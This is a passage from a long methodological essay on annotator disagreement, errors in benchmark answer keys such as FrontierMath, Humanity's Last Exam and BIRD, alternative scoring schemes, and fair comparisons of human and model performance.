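That conclusion seems too strong. A strict judge and a lenient one could agree on what is true and differ only in how well written a reason must be. The 16 pairings of writer and judge also include four in which people judge their own reasons, so a habit of favouring one's own work would look like an affinity between writer and judge. With only four annotators, any estimate of how much people differ is rough.

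The evidence for momentary noise is weaker still, because nobody labelled the pairs a second time. The analysis applies two definitions of error to the same labels and treats them as two occasions. Under the second definition, a label that differs from the consensus counts as correct if the annotator who gave it later rejected the reason for it. All four annotators rejected the entailment label on the Jesuit pair, but it would not count as an error under this definition.

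### What a fitted model can establish about reasons

Chew and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss limitations, describing their method as "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation. They note that some annotators may also regularly side with each other because they had the same training, or because one group are specialists and the other novices, in which case the specialists may know more.

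This limitation applies to any model fitted only to labels, including Dawid-Skene. Such a model can show that a difference between annotators is stable, identify the annotators and items involved, and predict unseen labels. It can't show why the annotators differ, because different reasons can lead to the same labels. Calling δ an "interpretation" and ρ a "tendency" doesn't change this. If a group of annotators marks the museum pair as entailment, they may be judging what is likely to be true, or they may have noticed only that both sentences are about the museum's displays.

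New items can separate explanations that the existing labels can't. For example, annotators who judge what is likely should say that "A guard followed a visitor" does not imply "A visitor followed a guard", while those who just compare the words will probably say that it does. If the group says it does not, shared words become a much less plausible explanation for their labels, though there may be other explanations that nobody has thought to test. The designer needs a hypothesis about annotators' reasons before choosing the item, and written explanations are a good source of hypotheses.

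### Annotators who contradict themselves

The framework needs repeated labels, which is a practical problem because people often label the same item differently the second time. In *Consistency is Key* (2025, first posted in 2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had crowdworkers label 50 items from each of four existing datasets twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks.

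| Task | Two people gave the same label | One person gave the same label twice |
|---|---|---|
| Is the post offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does the expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Average | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators contradicted their own earlier labels about a quarter of the time on average. The most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%, so a few careless workers don't explain the result. But the researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the rate is probably lower on ordinary items.

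The two columns are surprisingly close. On the two-option offensiveness task, people agreed with themselves 74.4% of the time. We would expect about that rate if each person had a settled view of every post but chose the other option by mistake 15% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745). If everyone also had the same views, two people would agree with each other equally often, but they agreed 68.3% of the time. Under these assumptions, their settled views would match on about 87% of posts, and most of the visible disagreement would come from mistakes. A designer who took 68.3% as the rate at which opinions match would greatly overestimate how much they differ.

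However, the assumption that annotators have settled views may be wrong. Someone who sees both sides of a borderline post may call it offensive one week and not the next, without making a mistake either time. One person's label for the parachute pair could change in the same way. Some of the 50–50 split in ChaosNLI may therefore reflect variation within individuals as well as disagreement between them, and 100 labels from 100 people can't show how much.

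Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would help explain disagreement. They expected people to disagree with each other on both subjective and ambiguous items, but to contradict themselves mainly on the ambiguous ones. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Abercrombie and colleagues report that the classes didn't predict either kind of agreement, so the test didn't support their theory. The test was not decisive, however, because the two researchers agreed poorly on the classes themselves, with kappas ranging from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks.

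The time between rounds also matters. Most of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed repeated items within the same session, when annotators may remember their earlier answers. Two studies that compared different intervals found that annotators became less consistent as the interval grew.

### Five sources of annotation problems

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five reasons a label may not match the truth it should capture, and argue that each calls for a different response.

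| Source | What has gone wrong | Suggested responses |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Retrain, give feedback or remove annotators |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the label | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't contain enough information | Process the data differently or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the set of labels |
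| Identity | The annotator isn't the kind of person the task requires | Remove annotators |

Some errors are honest mistakes. Harvey and colleagues' interviewees mostly blamed tiredness and shortcuts, such as judging a text's mood from a few keywords. The annotator's identity can also be a problem, as when an AI supplies some of the answers in a task meant to record human preferences. Those answers would be the wrong kind of evidence even if each one were sensible.

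The suggested response to subjectivity conflicts with Plank's advice to keep and publish the variation. Subjectivity is a problem only when the designers want an answer key that is prescriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense.

Harvey and colleagues recommend two additions to the usual agreement figures to help tell the sources of disagreement apart. One is to let annotators say that an item can't be labelled, which helps to distinguish missing information in the item from gaps in the instructions. This option is easy to add and should work if annotators use it honestly. The other is to have the same people label items repeatedly, which is meant to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity. Abercrombie and colleagues tested this idea without success, so for now repeated labelling is better for measuring how unstable labels are than for explaining why.

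Both additions are most useful when annotators disagree. If they all follow the same faulty shortcut, or all paste the question into the same AI model, they will agree with each other and probably give the same labels two weeks later. To catch this, designers need evidence from outside the group, such as items with independently known answers or labels from people with different training. Some of that evidence must cover the kind of item the group gets wrong. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees stressed that expert labels will continue to leave a problem undetected if they come from an unrepresentative part of the data.

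## How wrong or contested labels distort a model's score

Errors that survive these checks end up in the answer key, where each one can cost a point to a model that gets the item right. The effect is easiest to calculate for a task with two options. Let a be the share of items on which the model is right, and k the share on which the key is right. If the model's errors are independent of the key's, then:

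score = ak + (1 − a)(1 − k)

The first part is the share of items that both get right. The second is the share that both get wrong. These items also count as matches, because with two options there is only one wrong answer.

The table assumes a key that is right on 90% of items.

| Items the model gets right | Model's score | Mismatches in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 21% |
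| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Faulty labels matter most once models are more accurate than the labels. Most of a weak model's mismatches with the labels are its own mistakes, so reading them is a good way to learn what the model can't do. If a model is right 99% of the time and the labels are less accurate than that, reading the mismatches will mostly turn up errors in the labels.

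Independent errors shrink the differences between models' scores but don't change their order. With this key, the formula simplifies to 0.10 + 0.80a, so a model that improves by five points scores only four points higher. When answers are open-ended, such as a number, the model and the key rarely give the same wrong answer, so the score is close to ak.

But the errors may not be independent. Models learn from text and labels that people produced, so they can pick up misreadings that annotators share. A model that repeated all of this key's errors and made no others would score 100% while being right 90% of the time. If further training removed half of those misreadings, the model would be right 95% of the time, but its score would fall to 95%. If training removed them all, the model would be right every time and score 90%. A team that chose among these versions by score would therefore pick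 the least accurate one.

A model's score can hide problems with the labels, as happened with ratings of classroom teaching. Hardy (2025) found in *All that Glitters* that some models achieved "super-human" results on standard measures, although the experts' ratings were very unreliable. Methods that accounted for this unreliability revealed spurious correlations, as well as racial biases in both the models' and the humans' ratings.

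### When people disagree with the key

Researchers can check how well an answer key reflects people's answers by giving the same items to new people. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* for nine benchmark tasks that involve social or common-sense judgement. They collected 2,685 responses from 117 online participants, using 30 items from each task. On average, participants matched the official answer 69.7% of the time.

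| Task | Options | Responses that matched the key |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| What characters believe and do | 2 | 82% |
| Irony | 2 | 73% |
| Dark humor | 2 | 73% |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 2 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% |
| Everyday social situations | 3 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% |
| Supportive language | 3 | 45% |

The supportive-language task has three labels (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so guessing would match the key about a third of the time. People did better than that, at 45%, but Ying and colleagues put chance at 50% and describe people as doing worse than chance.

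One remark in this task is "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label is "unsupportive", but participants gave it an average of 69.4 on a scale where 100 meant "definitely supportive". The remark sounds like part of an argument. It supports whoever wants to discuss the art, but it could be unsupportive towards someone who objected, and readers can't tell from the remark whom the question is about. The person who chose the label may have been thinking of the objector, while participants may have been thinking of the artist or her defenders.

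The participants used sliders where the benchmarks have fixed choices, and changing the answer options can change how people judge an item. Ying and colleagues converted the sliders to labels in three ways:

- If a task had two opposite labels and one slider, they split the slider at the midpoint.
- For supportive language, they split it into thirds.
- If a task had several written answers, each answer had its own slider, and the highest-rated one counted as the person's choice.

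The split into thirds probably explains some of the 45%. Someone who rated a remark at 60 counted as calling it neutral, but might have picked "supportive" from a list. The split doesn't explain the result for the remark about art, because only ratings of 33 or below would have matched the key.

Rating each answer on its own slider is a problem when several answers are good. In one item, Jan searches a house because she is scared that a robber could be inside, and the question is why she searched it. Most participants rated all three answers ("Be safe", "Was afraid of criminals" and "Secure") very likely, but only the second is correct in the answer key. A one-point difference between two answers was enough to decide which one counted.

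The format should matter much less on the four tasks with one slider and two labels, since someone who moved the slider past the midpoint would probably have chosen the label on that side. People matched the key 72% or 73% of the time on each of these tasks. Leaving out supportive language raises the overall average only to 73%. Sliders therefore seem to explain a small part of the disagreement, though the best test would be to give similar people the original choices.

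A 70% average match rate with the answer key does not imply that 30% of the labels are wrong, because the average doesn't show how the disagreements are spread across items. Suppose each person had a 70% chance of matching the key on every item. A majority of 11 people, about the number who rated each remark for supportiveness, would then match the key on 92% of items. But the average would also be 70% if everyone matched the key on 70% of items and nobody did on the rest, and the majority would then reject 30% of the labels.

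A label can be correct even if most people reject it. One item in the dark humor task is a riddle about the difference between jelly and jam, with the punch line "You can't jelly a clown into the tiny car." Ying and colleagues list it among the items whose label, here "joke", doesn't fit people's intuitions. But the riddle is clearly written as a joke that depends on the second meaning of "jam", so the participants were wrong if the labels are supposed to record what the writer intended.

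Ying and colleagues recommend using people's own responses as the answer key, but only for benchmarks that test whether a model is human-like. The restriction matters because a model that missed the joke about the clown might be more human-like, but it would be worse at recognising jokes.

### Expert keys that models helped to correct

Strong models can also help find errors in an answer key. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, started an AI-assisted review in 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May.

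Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a corrected version of the benchmark released in June 2026, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350. If every error had made the official answer impossible to reach, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the old version. The actual maximum may have been higher, because a solver can sometimes guess the intended question despite the error.

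Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose and the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, reached 87% on the main set of problems. The formula predicts a general rise with little change in ranking when the key's errors affect all models alike.

One public FrontierMath problem contained an error in its statement. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models correctly answered the problem as written. Their answers were marked wrong because the key contained the answer to the problem the writer intended, which could not be inferred from the statement.

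Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects, needed even more corrections. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check each question, its official answer and its explanation. Several leading models also attempted each question up to eight times, which helped identify questions where the models strongly disagreed with the official answer. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.

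The table shows models' accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed, since correcting an explanation doesn't affect scores.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
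| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

No model overtook another on the full set, but GPT-5.2 went from third to first on the corrected questions. The gains of 30 to 40 points on those questions suggest that most of the corrections are improvements. However, models proposed some of the corrections. If the leading models share a mistake, reviewers who saw them agree may have accepted it, and the new answer key would then count it as correct. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen didn't gain more than the other models.

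Some corrections replace one reading of a question with another. One question is about a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task is to say how often the target accepts when the same model fills both roles. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two roles use slightly different calculations on a graphics chip, so the numbers don't match exactly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But the question described a sanity check, and its writer seems to have been thinking about what an engineer would see in practice. If so, the correction changed the question, which the team's rules were meant to prevent.

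### A case where the ranking changed

Correcting the answer key changed rankings much more in BIRD, a benchmark where models turn questions into SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an AI reviewer that runs each official query on the database and flags possible errors. After checking these reports and looking for similar errors themselves, they found faults in 52.8% of the 498 items in one part of BIRD. They also found faults in 62.8% of the 121 items with public answers in a second benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow.

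One BIRD item asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12. A note supplied with the question equates this with "K-12", which includes kindergarten, and the official query counts kindergarten children. A system would have to follow the note rather than the question to match the official answer.

The researchers corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD items and rescored 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and others moved by up to nine places. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

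Each of the 100 items counts for one percentage point, so a few corrections can reorder systems with similar scores. But the small sample is unlikely to explain the whole change, because before correction the systems' ranking on it was similar to their ranking on the full set (a correlation of 0.85).

Correcting the answer key changed the systems' ranking more than it should have if their errors were independent of the key's, so some systems probably matched the key's mistakes more often than others did. This may be because developers tuned those systems on BIRD's own examples, and the systems learned the annotators' habits. Jin and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, some systems ranked high partly because they imitated errors.

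### Scoring against the spread of answers

Correcting an answer key works only if each item has one right answer. For items with several, Ying and colleagues, like Chew and colleagues, recommend comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and the shares of people who chose each answer. Lower scores are better. If 70% of people call a post intolerant and the model gives that label a probability of 90%, the squared difference is 0.2², or 0.04.

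This method assumes that each label reflects a sincere and legitimate reading, and that the annotators resemble the people whose views matter. It treats slips as opinions. In one of the earlier calculations about "Some elephants are mammals", 75% of annotators read "some" as "at least some", but slips reduced the share of "true" answers to 70%. A model that correctly estimated 75% would get a worse Brier score than one that estimated 70%.

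Scores are also noisy when each item has only a few labels. If 60% of a population would choose a label, a model that correctly predicted 60% would have an average squared error of about 0.05 against random samples of five people, compared with 0.002 against samples of 100.

The spread of labels also doesn't show whether individual annotators are unsure. People disagree about whether the dress in a famous photograph is blue and black or white and gold, but each person is usually certain. Ying and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate their confidence separately from their judgement, and many were confident in ratings near the middle of the scale.

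*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) scores models differently depending on how much people agreed. It uses 300 TikTok posts related to a German state election, with human answers to five questions about each. For the two questions with high agreement, it compares models with the majority label using F1, where higher is better. For the other three, it compares them with the spread of labels using the Brier score. The table gives results for small, medium and large versions of two model families.

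| Question about the post | Agreement (alpha) | Measure | Gemma 3: small, medium, large | Qwen 2.5 VL: small, medium, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it political? | 0.81 | F1 | 0.91, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.83, 0.95 |
| Is it about Saxony? | 0.74 | F1 | 0.42, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.52, 0.40, 0.84 |
| Is it meant to amuse or excite? | 0.55 | Brier | 0.38, 0.29, 0.37 | 0.29, 0.28, 0.26 |
| Is it intolerant? | 0.48 | Brier | 0.37, 0.17, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.12, 0.20 |
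| Does it encourage reflection? | 0.38 | Brier | 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.23 |

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that large models do best where people agree, while medium-sized ones often capture disagreement better. Medium-sized models did capture disagreement better on intolerance in both model families, but on the other two contested questions the largest Qwen model did best. On the question about reflection, size made little difference.

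Most of the models captured disagreement poorly. As the paper describes the Brier score, a program that answered 50% for every post could never score worse than 0.25, yet 13 of the 18 scores are 0.25 or worse. This may be partly because the researchers used each model's average answer over five runs as its probability, so a model that gave the same answer every time counted as completely certain. They suggest that the training that teaches models to follow instructions also makes them overconfident.

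The results don't show that models do worse where people disagree, because F1 and Brier scores aren't comparable. The researchers also divided the material by question, not by post, so a blatantly intolerant post falls in the low-agreement group even if every annotator gave it the same label.

### Accepting more than one answer

Another approach is to give a model credit for any reasonable answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might say no, because the word is an affectionate name for fans of the Green Bay Packers football team. A Dutch person might say yes, because it was a slur during the Second World War. Both answers are therefore valid, and a model's true score is the share of its answers that are valid.

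A key with one answer per item underestimates how often a model gives a valid answer. Suppose a fifth of the items in a two-option task have two valid answers, and the model's answer and the key's answer to these items are each chosen at random. A model that always gives a valid answer will score 90% on average. Guerdan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data, and the underestimate grew with the share of such items. But an underestimate is certain only if every answer in the key is valid. If some are wrong and the model repeats those mistakes, its score can be too high.

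Designers also have to decide which answers are reasonable. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a label is reasonable if someone who would choose a different one can still accept some line of reasoning that leads to it. This definition fits the Cheesehead example well, since an American who learned about the slur could understand a "yes". Applying it doesn't require knowing how the original annotator reasoned, so a careless label passes if somebody else can think of a good argument for it.

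Chochlakis and colleagues also use models to apply a version of this test. They show a model an item with its label among the worked examples, then ask it to label the same item. If the model gives a different label, they treat the original as suspect. In their experiments, models reproduced real labels much more often than random ones. But if this method were used to build an answer key, model outputs would partly determine which human opinions count as reasonable, and similar models would then score higher for agreeing.

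A more direct approach is to show people a model's answers and ask whether they are acceptable. Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) did this in *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* for a task that links names in a text to Wikipedia pages. Workers approved nearly all of the models' links, although the same models had scored much lower when their links had to match the dataset's exactly. In most cases, workers approved the models' links more often than the dataset's.

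Ding and colleagues note that people tend to accept whatever they are shown, which probably raised the approval rates. This tendency doesn't explain why workers approved the models' links more often than the official ones, since they saw both in the same way. The models may have linked more of the obvious names and skipped difficult ones, because a missing link doesn't lower the approval rate.

Accepting several answers also makes a test less informative. If 40% of the items in a two-option task accept both answers, random guessing scores 70% on average. A model could label "Cheesehead" a slur in one item and a compliment in the next, with no change in context, and get full credit both times. Accepting several answers therefore works better for testing whether a model's answers are defensible than for testing whether it applies one standard consistently.

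### Reporting a range of scores

Listing the valid answers for every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues suggest estimating how many items have more than one and reporting a range for the model's score. In a simplified example, a model matches the key on 80 of 100 items with three options each, and a check of a random sample suggests that 15 of the 100 have more than one valid answer. If none of those 15 are among the 20 mismatches, the model's true score is 80%. If all 15 are, and the model gave a valid answer each time, its true score is 95%.

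The range is narrower if the designers know which 15 items have several valid answers. If the model matched the key on ten of them, only its answers to the other five could be valid despite being marked wrong, so the range shrinks to between 80% and 85%. A second model with a range of 83% to 88% would score three points higher on the original key, but it might be better or worse than the first.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest identifying such items cheaply by picking the ones on which annotators disagree most. This assumes that annotators disagree because they read an item in different but reasonable ways. Careless annotators would create disagreement on items with one clear answer, which would make the range too wide. If all the annotators misread an item in the same way, the method would count it as settled, and the true score could fall outside the range.

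### Letting annotators choose every reasonable option

All of these methods have to infer from one label per person whether that person would have accepted another label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes letting annotators select every option they find reasonable. The paper applies this to AI judges, models that grade the output of other models. Developers usually choose a judge by how well its grades agree with people's.

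Their model describes a forced choice as the result of three things:

forced choices = F × E × θ

Here θ is how common each set of acceptable options is among annotators who answer carefully, and it is the only term that represents their actual readings. E gives the chances of slips, such as overlooking an option, and F describes how annotators choose when they find more than one option reasonable.

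An example without slips shows why F matters. Suppose 30% of people think a comment can only be called toxic, 40% think it can only be called not toxic, and 30% find both labels reasonable. If the last group always chooses "not toxic" when forced to pick one label, 30% of all answers will be "toxic". An AI judge with the same views that always chooses "toxic" in doubtful cases will answer "toxic" 60% of the time. But the judge and the people would give the same answers if they could select both labels.

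The same problem can make a bad judge look good if its tendencies in doubtful cases happen to cancel out a real difference in views. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using sets of reasonable options, though the typical gap may be much smaller.

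This method provides more direct evidence about readings than the others, but its model assumes that everyone is equally likely to make a mistake and has the same habits in doubtful cases. These assumptions may be unrealistic, since annotators' strictness varied widely in Chew and colleagues' analysis. People can also select only the readings they know. An American who has never heard of the Dutch slur will mark "no" as the only reasonable answer for "Cheesehead", and the designers won't learn that the item is ambiguous unless they also ask someone who knows the slur.

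## Comparing people and models on the same questions

A better answer key makes scores more accurate, but a score only records what a person or model did on a test. Psychologists call this performance and distinguish it from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Claims that a model is above or below human level are usually about competence, but the evidence for them is nearly always performance on a test.

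The distinction between performance and competence comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with a sentence containing the words "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked." English speakers who lose track of this sentence know how clauses fit together but have run out of working memory, whereas English speakers who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin don't know the language. Both groups would fail a comprehension test, and their scores wouldn't show the difference. People can also perform well without the competence being tested, as when a student passes an exam by copying.

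### Three ways to make a comparison fair

Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines seldom distinguish what a subject knows from what it does, although psychologists who study infants have to. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know that things fall, and may drop toys only because they can't yet control their hands well.

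He recommends three ways to separate such limits from real differences in ability:

- **Give machines human limits.** A program can read every pixel of a photo, while human eyes blur fine detail. Elsayed and colleagues, whose altered photos misled hurried people, put a model of the retina in front of their image classifiers. To fool those classifiers, an alteration had to survive the blurring, and the ones that did could make a cat look like a dog to people too.
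- **Give people machine limits.** Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems bizarre until one remembers that they must choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** Psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward wouldn't motivate both.

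Firestone's example of an adapted task is recognising objects from small patches of a photo. Researchers found the patches by testing people, who could identify an airplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel but became much less accurate when the patch was slightly smaller. The accuracy of image classifiers on the same patches declined gradually, so the researchers concluded that people rely on distinct features and classifiers don't. When another team found patches by testing a classifier instead, the classifier's accuracy dropped just as suddenly as people's had. People and classifiers needed different pieces of the photo, but the supposed difference in how they recognise objects had disappeared.

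This result conflicts with the usual advice to give people and models identical items. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) builds on Firestone's argument but recommends matching the items as closely as possible. Identical items are essential for comparing how many questions people and models answer correctly, but they can mislead researchers who want to know whether people and models work in similar ways.

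Adapting tasks also carries a risk, because a researcher who keeps adjusting a test may eventually find a version on which any difference disappears. Firestone answers that some differences survive. In 2018, researchers trained nine image classifiers to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best classifier had learned almost nothing from a million. This difference is convincing because giving the classifiers human limits wouldn't have helped them, both sides chose between the same two answers, and the task wasn't tailored to people, since even ducklings can do something similar. The finding applies to those classifiers and not to current models.

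### Speech that people supposedly couldn't understand

A test can also underestimate people. In 2016, researchers distorted voice commands so that a speech recognition program could still follow them but people heard only noise. They asked listeners to write down what they heard and, because nobody could, concluded that people couldn't understand the commands.

Writing down a whole sentence is a demanding test, because someone who catches half the words may write nothing. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) made new clips with the same method and gave people easier ways to show what they had understood. They recruited 100 online workers for each of their five experiments, and guessing would have been right half the time.

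| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips contains speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Judge whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the next word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the next word, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The sums are the most informative, because one misheard word usually changes the answer. Someone who heard only "minus" could still guess the smaller option, but people did equally well (67.8%) on the sums where that guess would have been wrong.

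These results show that people understood some of the speech, but not that they understood it as well as the program did. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer to a sum, 64.6% correct means that they knew about 29% of the answers. The next-word tasks also used only the 20 phrases, out of 54, that earlier participants had most reliably recognised as speech. People and the program still differ, but by less than the original 0% suggested.

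Models, like people, can have abilities that their answers don't show. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss two ways to test a model's grammar. One is to ask the model which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is better English. The other is to check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, apparently because answering a question about grammar requires an extra skill.

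### Lampinen's grammar comparison

Preparation can affect results as much as the form of the question does. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested language models on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." The models had to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys". Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that the models were almost perfect when "near the cabinet" was left out and worse than chance when it was included. People generally did better than the models on the longer sentences.

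Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. He tested two versions of the Chinchilla model with example sentences in the prompt. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than them on almost every type of sentence. Lampinen noted that two examples contain less information than the people's instructions.

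Part of the improvement may have come from using Chinchilla, a different model from those in the original study. But both versions improved further with eight examples, so the examples clearly helped. People needed preparation too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports Lampinen's finding that even trained participants performed near chance the first few times they saw the hardest sentences.

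Language models have since improved so much that the original gap is mainly of historical interest. Lappin cites a 2025 argument by Oh and Linzen that models now surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to everything earlier in the text. If so, the comparison has become unfair to people. Chomsky's distinction excludes limits such as poor memory from grammatical knowledge, so a fair test of that knowledge might let people reread each sentence and take notes.

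A later test shows how much a model's own limits matter. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked questions about sentences with up to six nested clauses. Some sentences described plausible events, such as a dog chasing a cat, and others had the same structure but described odd events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. A model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the easiest questions about the most deeply nested sentences.

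| | Plausible events | Odd events |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mode | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| With extended thinking | 94.6% | 91.9% |

In standard mode, the model seems to have relied on what usually happens in the world. The 38-point gap shrank to 3 points when the model could reason before answering, so it could follow the structure but needed more steps. Time limits can affect people similarly. In *HumanVQA*, many more models outperformed people when people saw each image only briefly.

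The same study concludes that people process these sentences differently from models, because people's accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% to 39% over the first three levels of nesting and then rose to 72% at the fourth. But each percentage comes from three people answering six questions about one sentence, so the rise may just mean that the fourth sentence was easier. Madhusudan and colleagues also showed each person only one sentence so that nobody could get used to the format. Given Lampinen's results, this probably lowered people's scores.

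Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of that ability. They argue that a model that has the ability may still fail because the test makes extra demands, because the model has too little computation, or because memorised answers interfere with a general method it has learned.

It is hard to decide which of a task's demands are extra to the ability being tested. Models once matched people on puzzles such as "ABC is to ABD as MNO is to what?" but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics took this as evidence that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did poorly. Millière and Rathkopf find this explanation plausible, but one could also argue that working with an unfamiliar order is part of what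 the puzzle tests. The defence is convincing only if the models succeed when given help with counting, since otherwise any failure could be blamed on an extra demand.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) looked for the opposite problem, in which a high score overstates an ability. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 rule-finding puzzles with coloured grids, like those in ARC but simpler. Each puzzle is about one of 16 concepts, such as "above and below".

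Three models received the puzzles as images and as text, with each colour represented by a digit from 0 to 9. They had one attempt at each puzzle and had to give a rule and a grid. In some tests they could also write and run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study in which online participants saw images, drew their answers with an editing tool and described the rule. The table shows the share of correct grids on the first attempt.

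| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | not tested |

OpenAI's o3 scored 4 points above people when it received text, but at best 44 points below them when it received images, as people did. Claude's score depended on the scoring rules, rising from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost the same as people's, if correct grids in the wrong format count. Results also differed widely between concepts. With text and Python, o3 did better than people on counting (80% to 61%) but far worse on cleaning up stray marks (47% to 89%), so a different mix of puzzles could have changed which of them scored higher overall.

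The researchers then compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers had in mind. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and one person wrote that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the examples, but it relied on digits that were only an arbitrary code for the colours, and it produced the wrong grid. The researchers called rules that fit the examples but differed from the intended rule "correct-unintended". On other puzzles, unintended rules happened to produce the right grid.

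The next table covers correct grids only. The models had text and Python.

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

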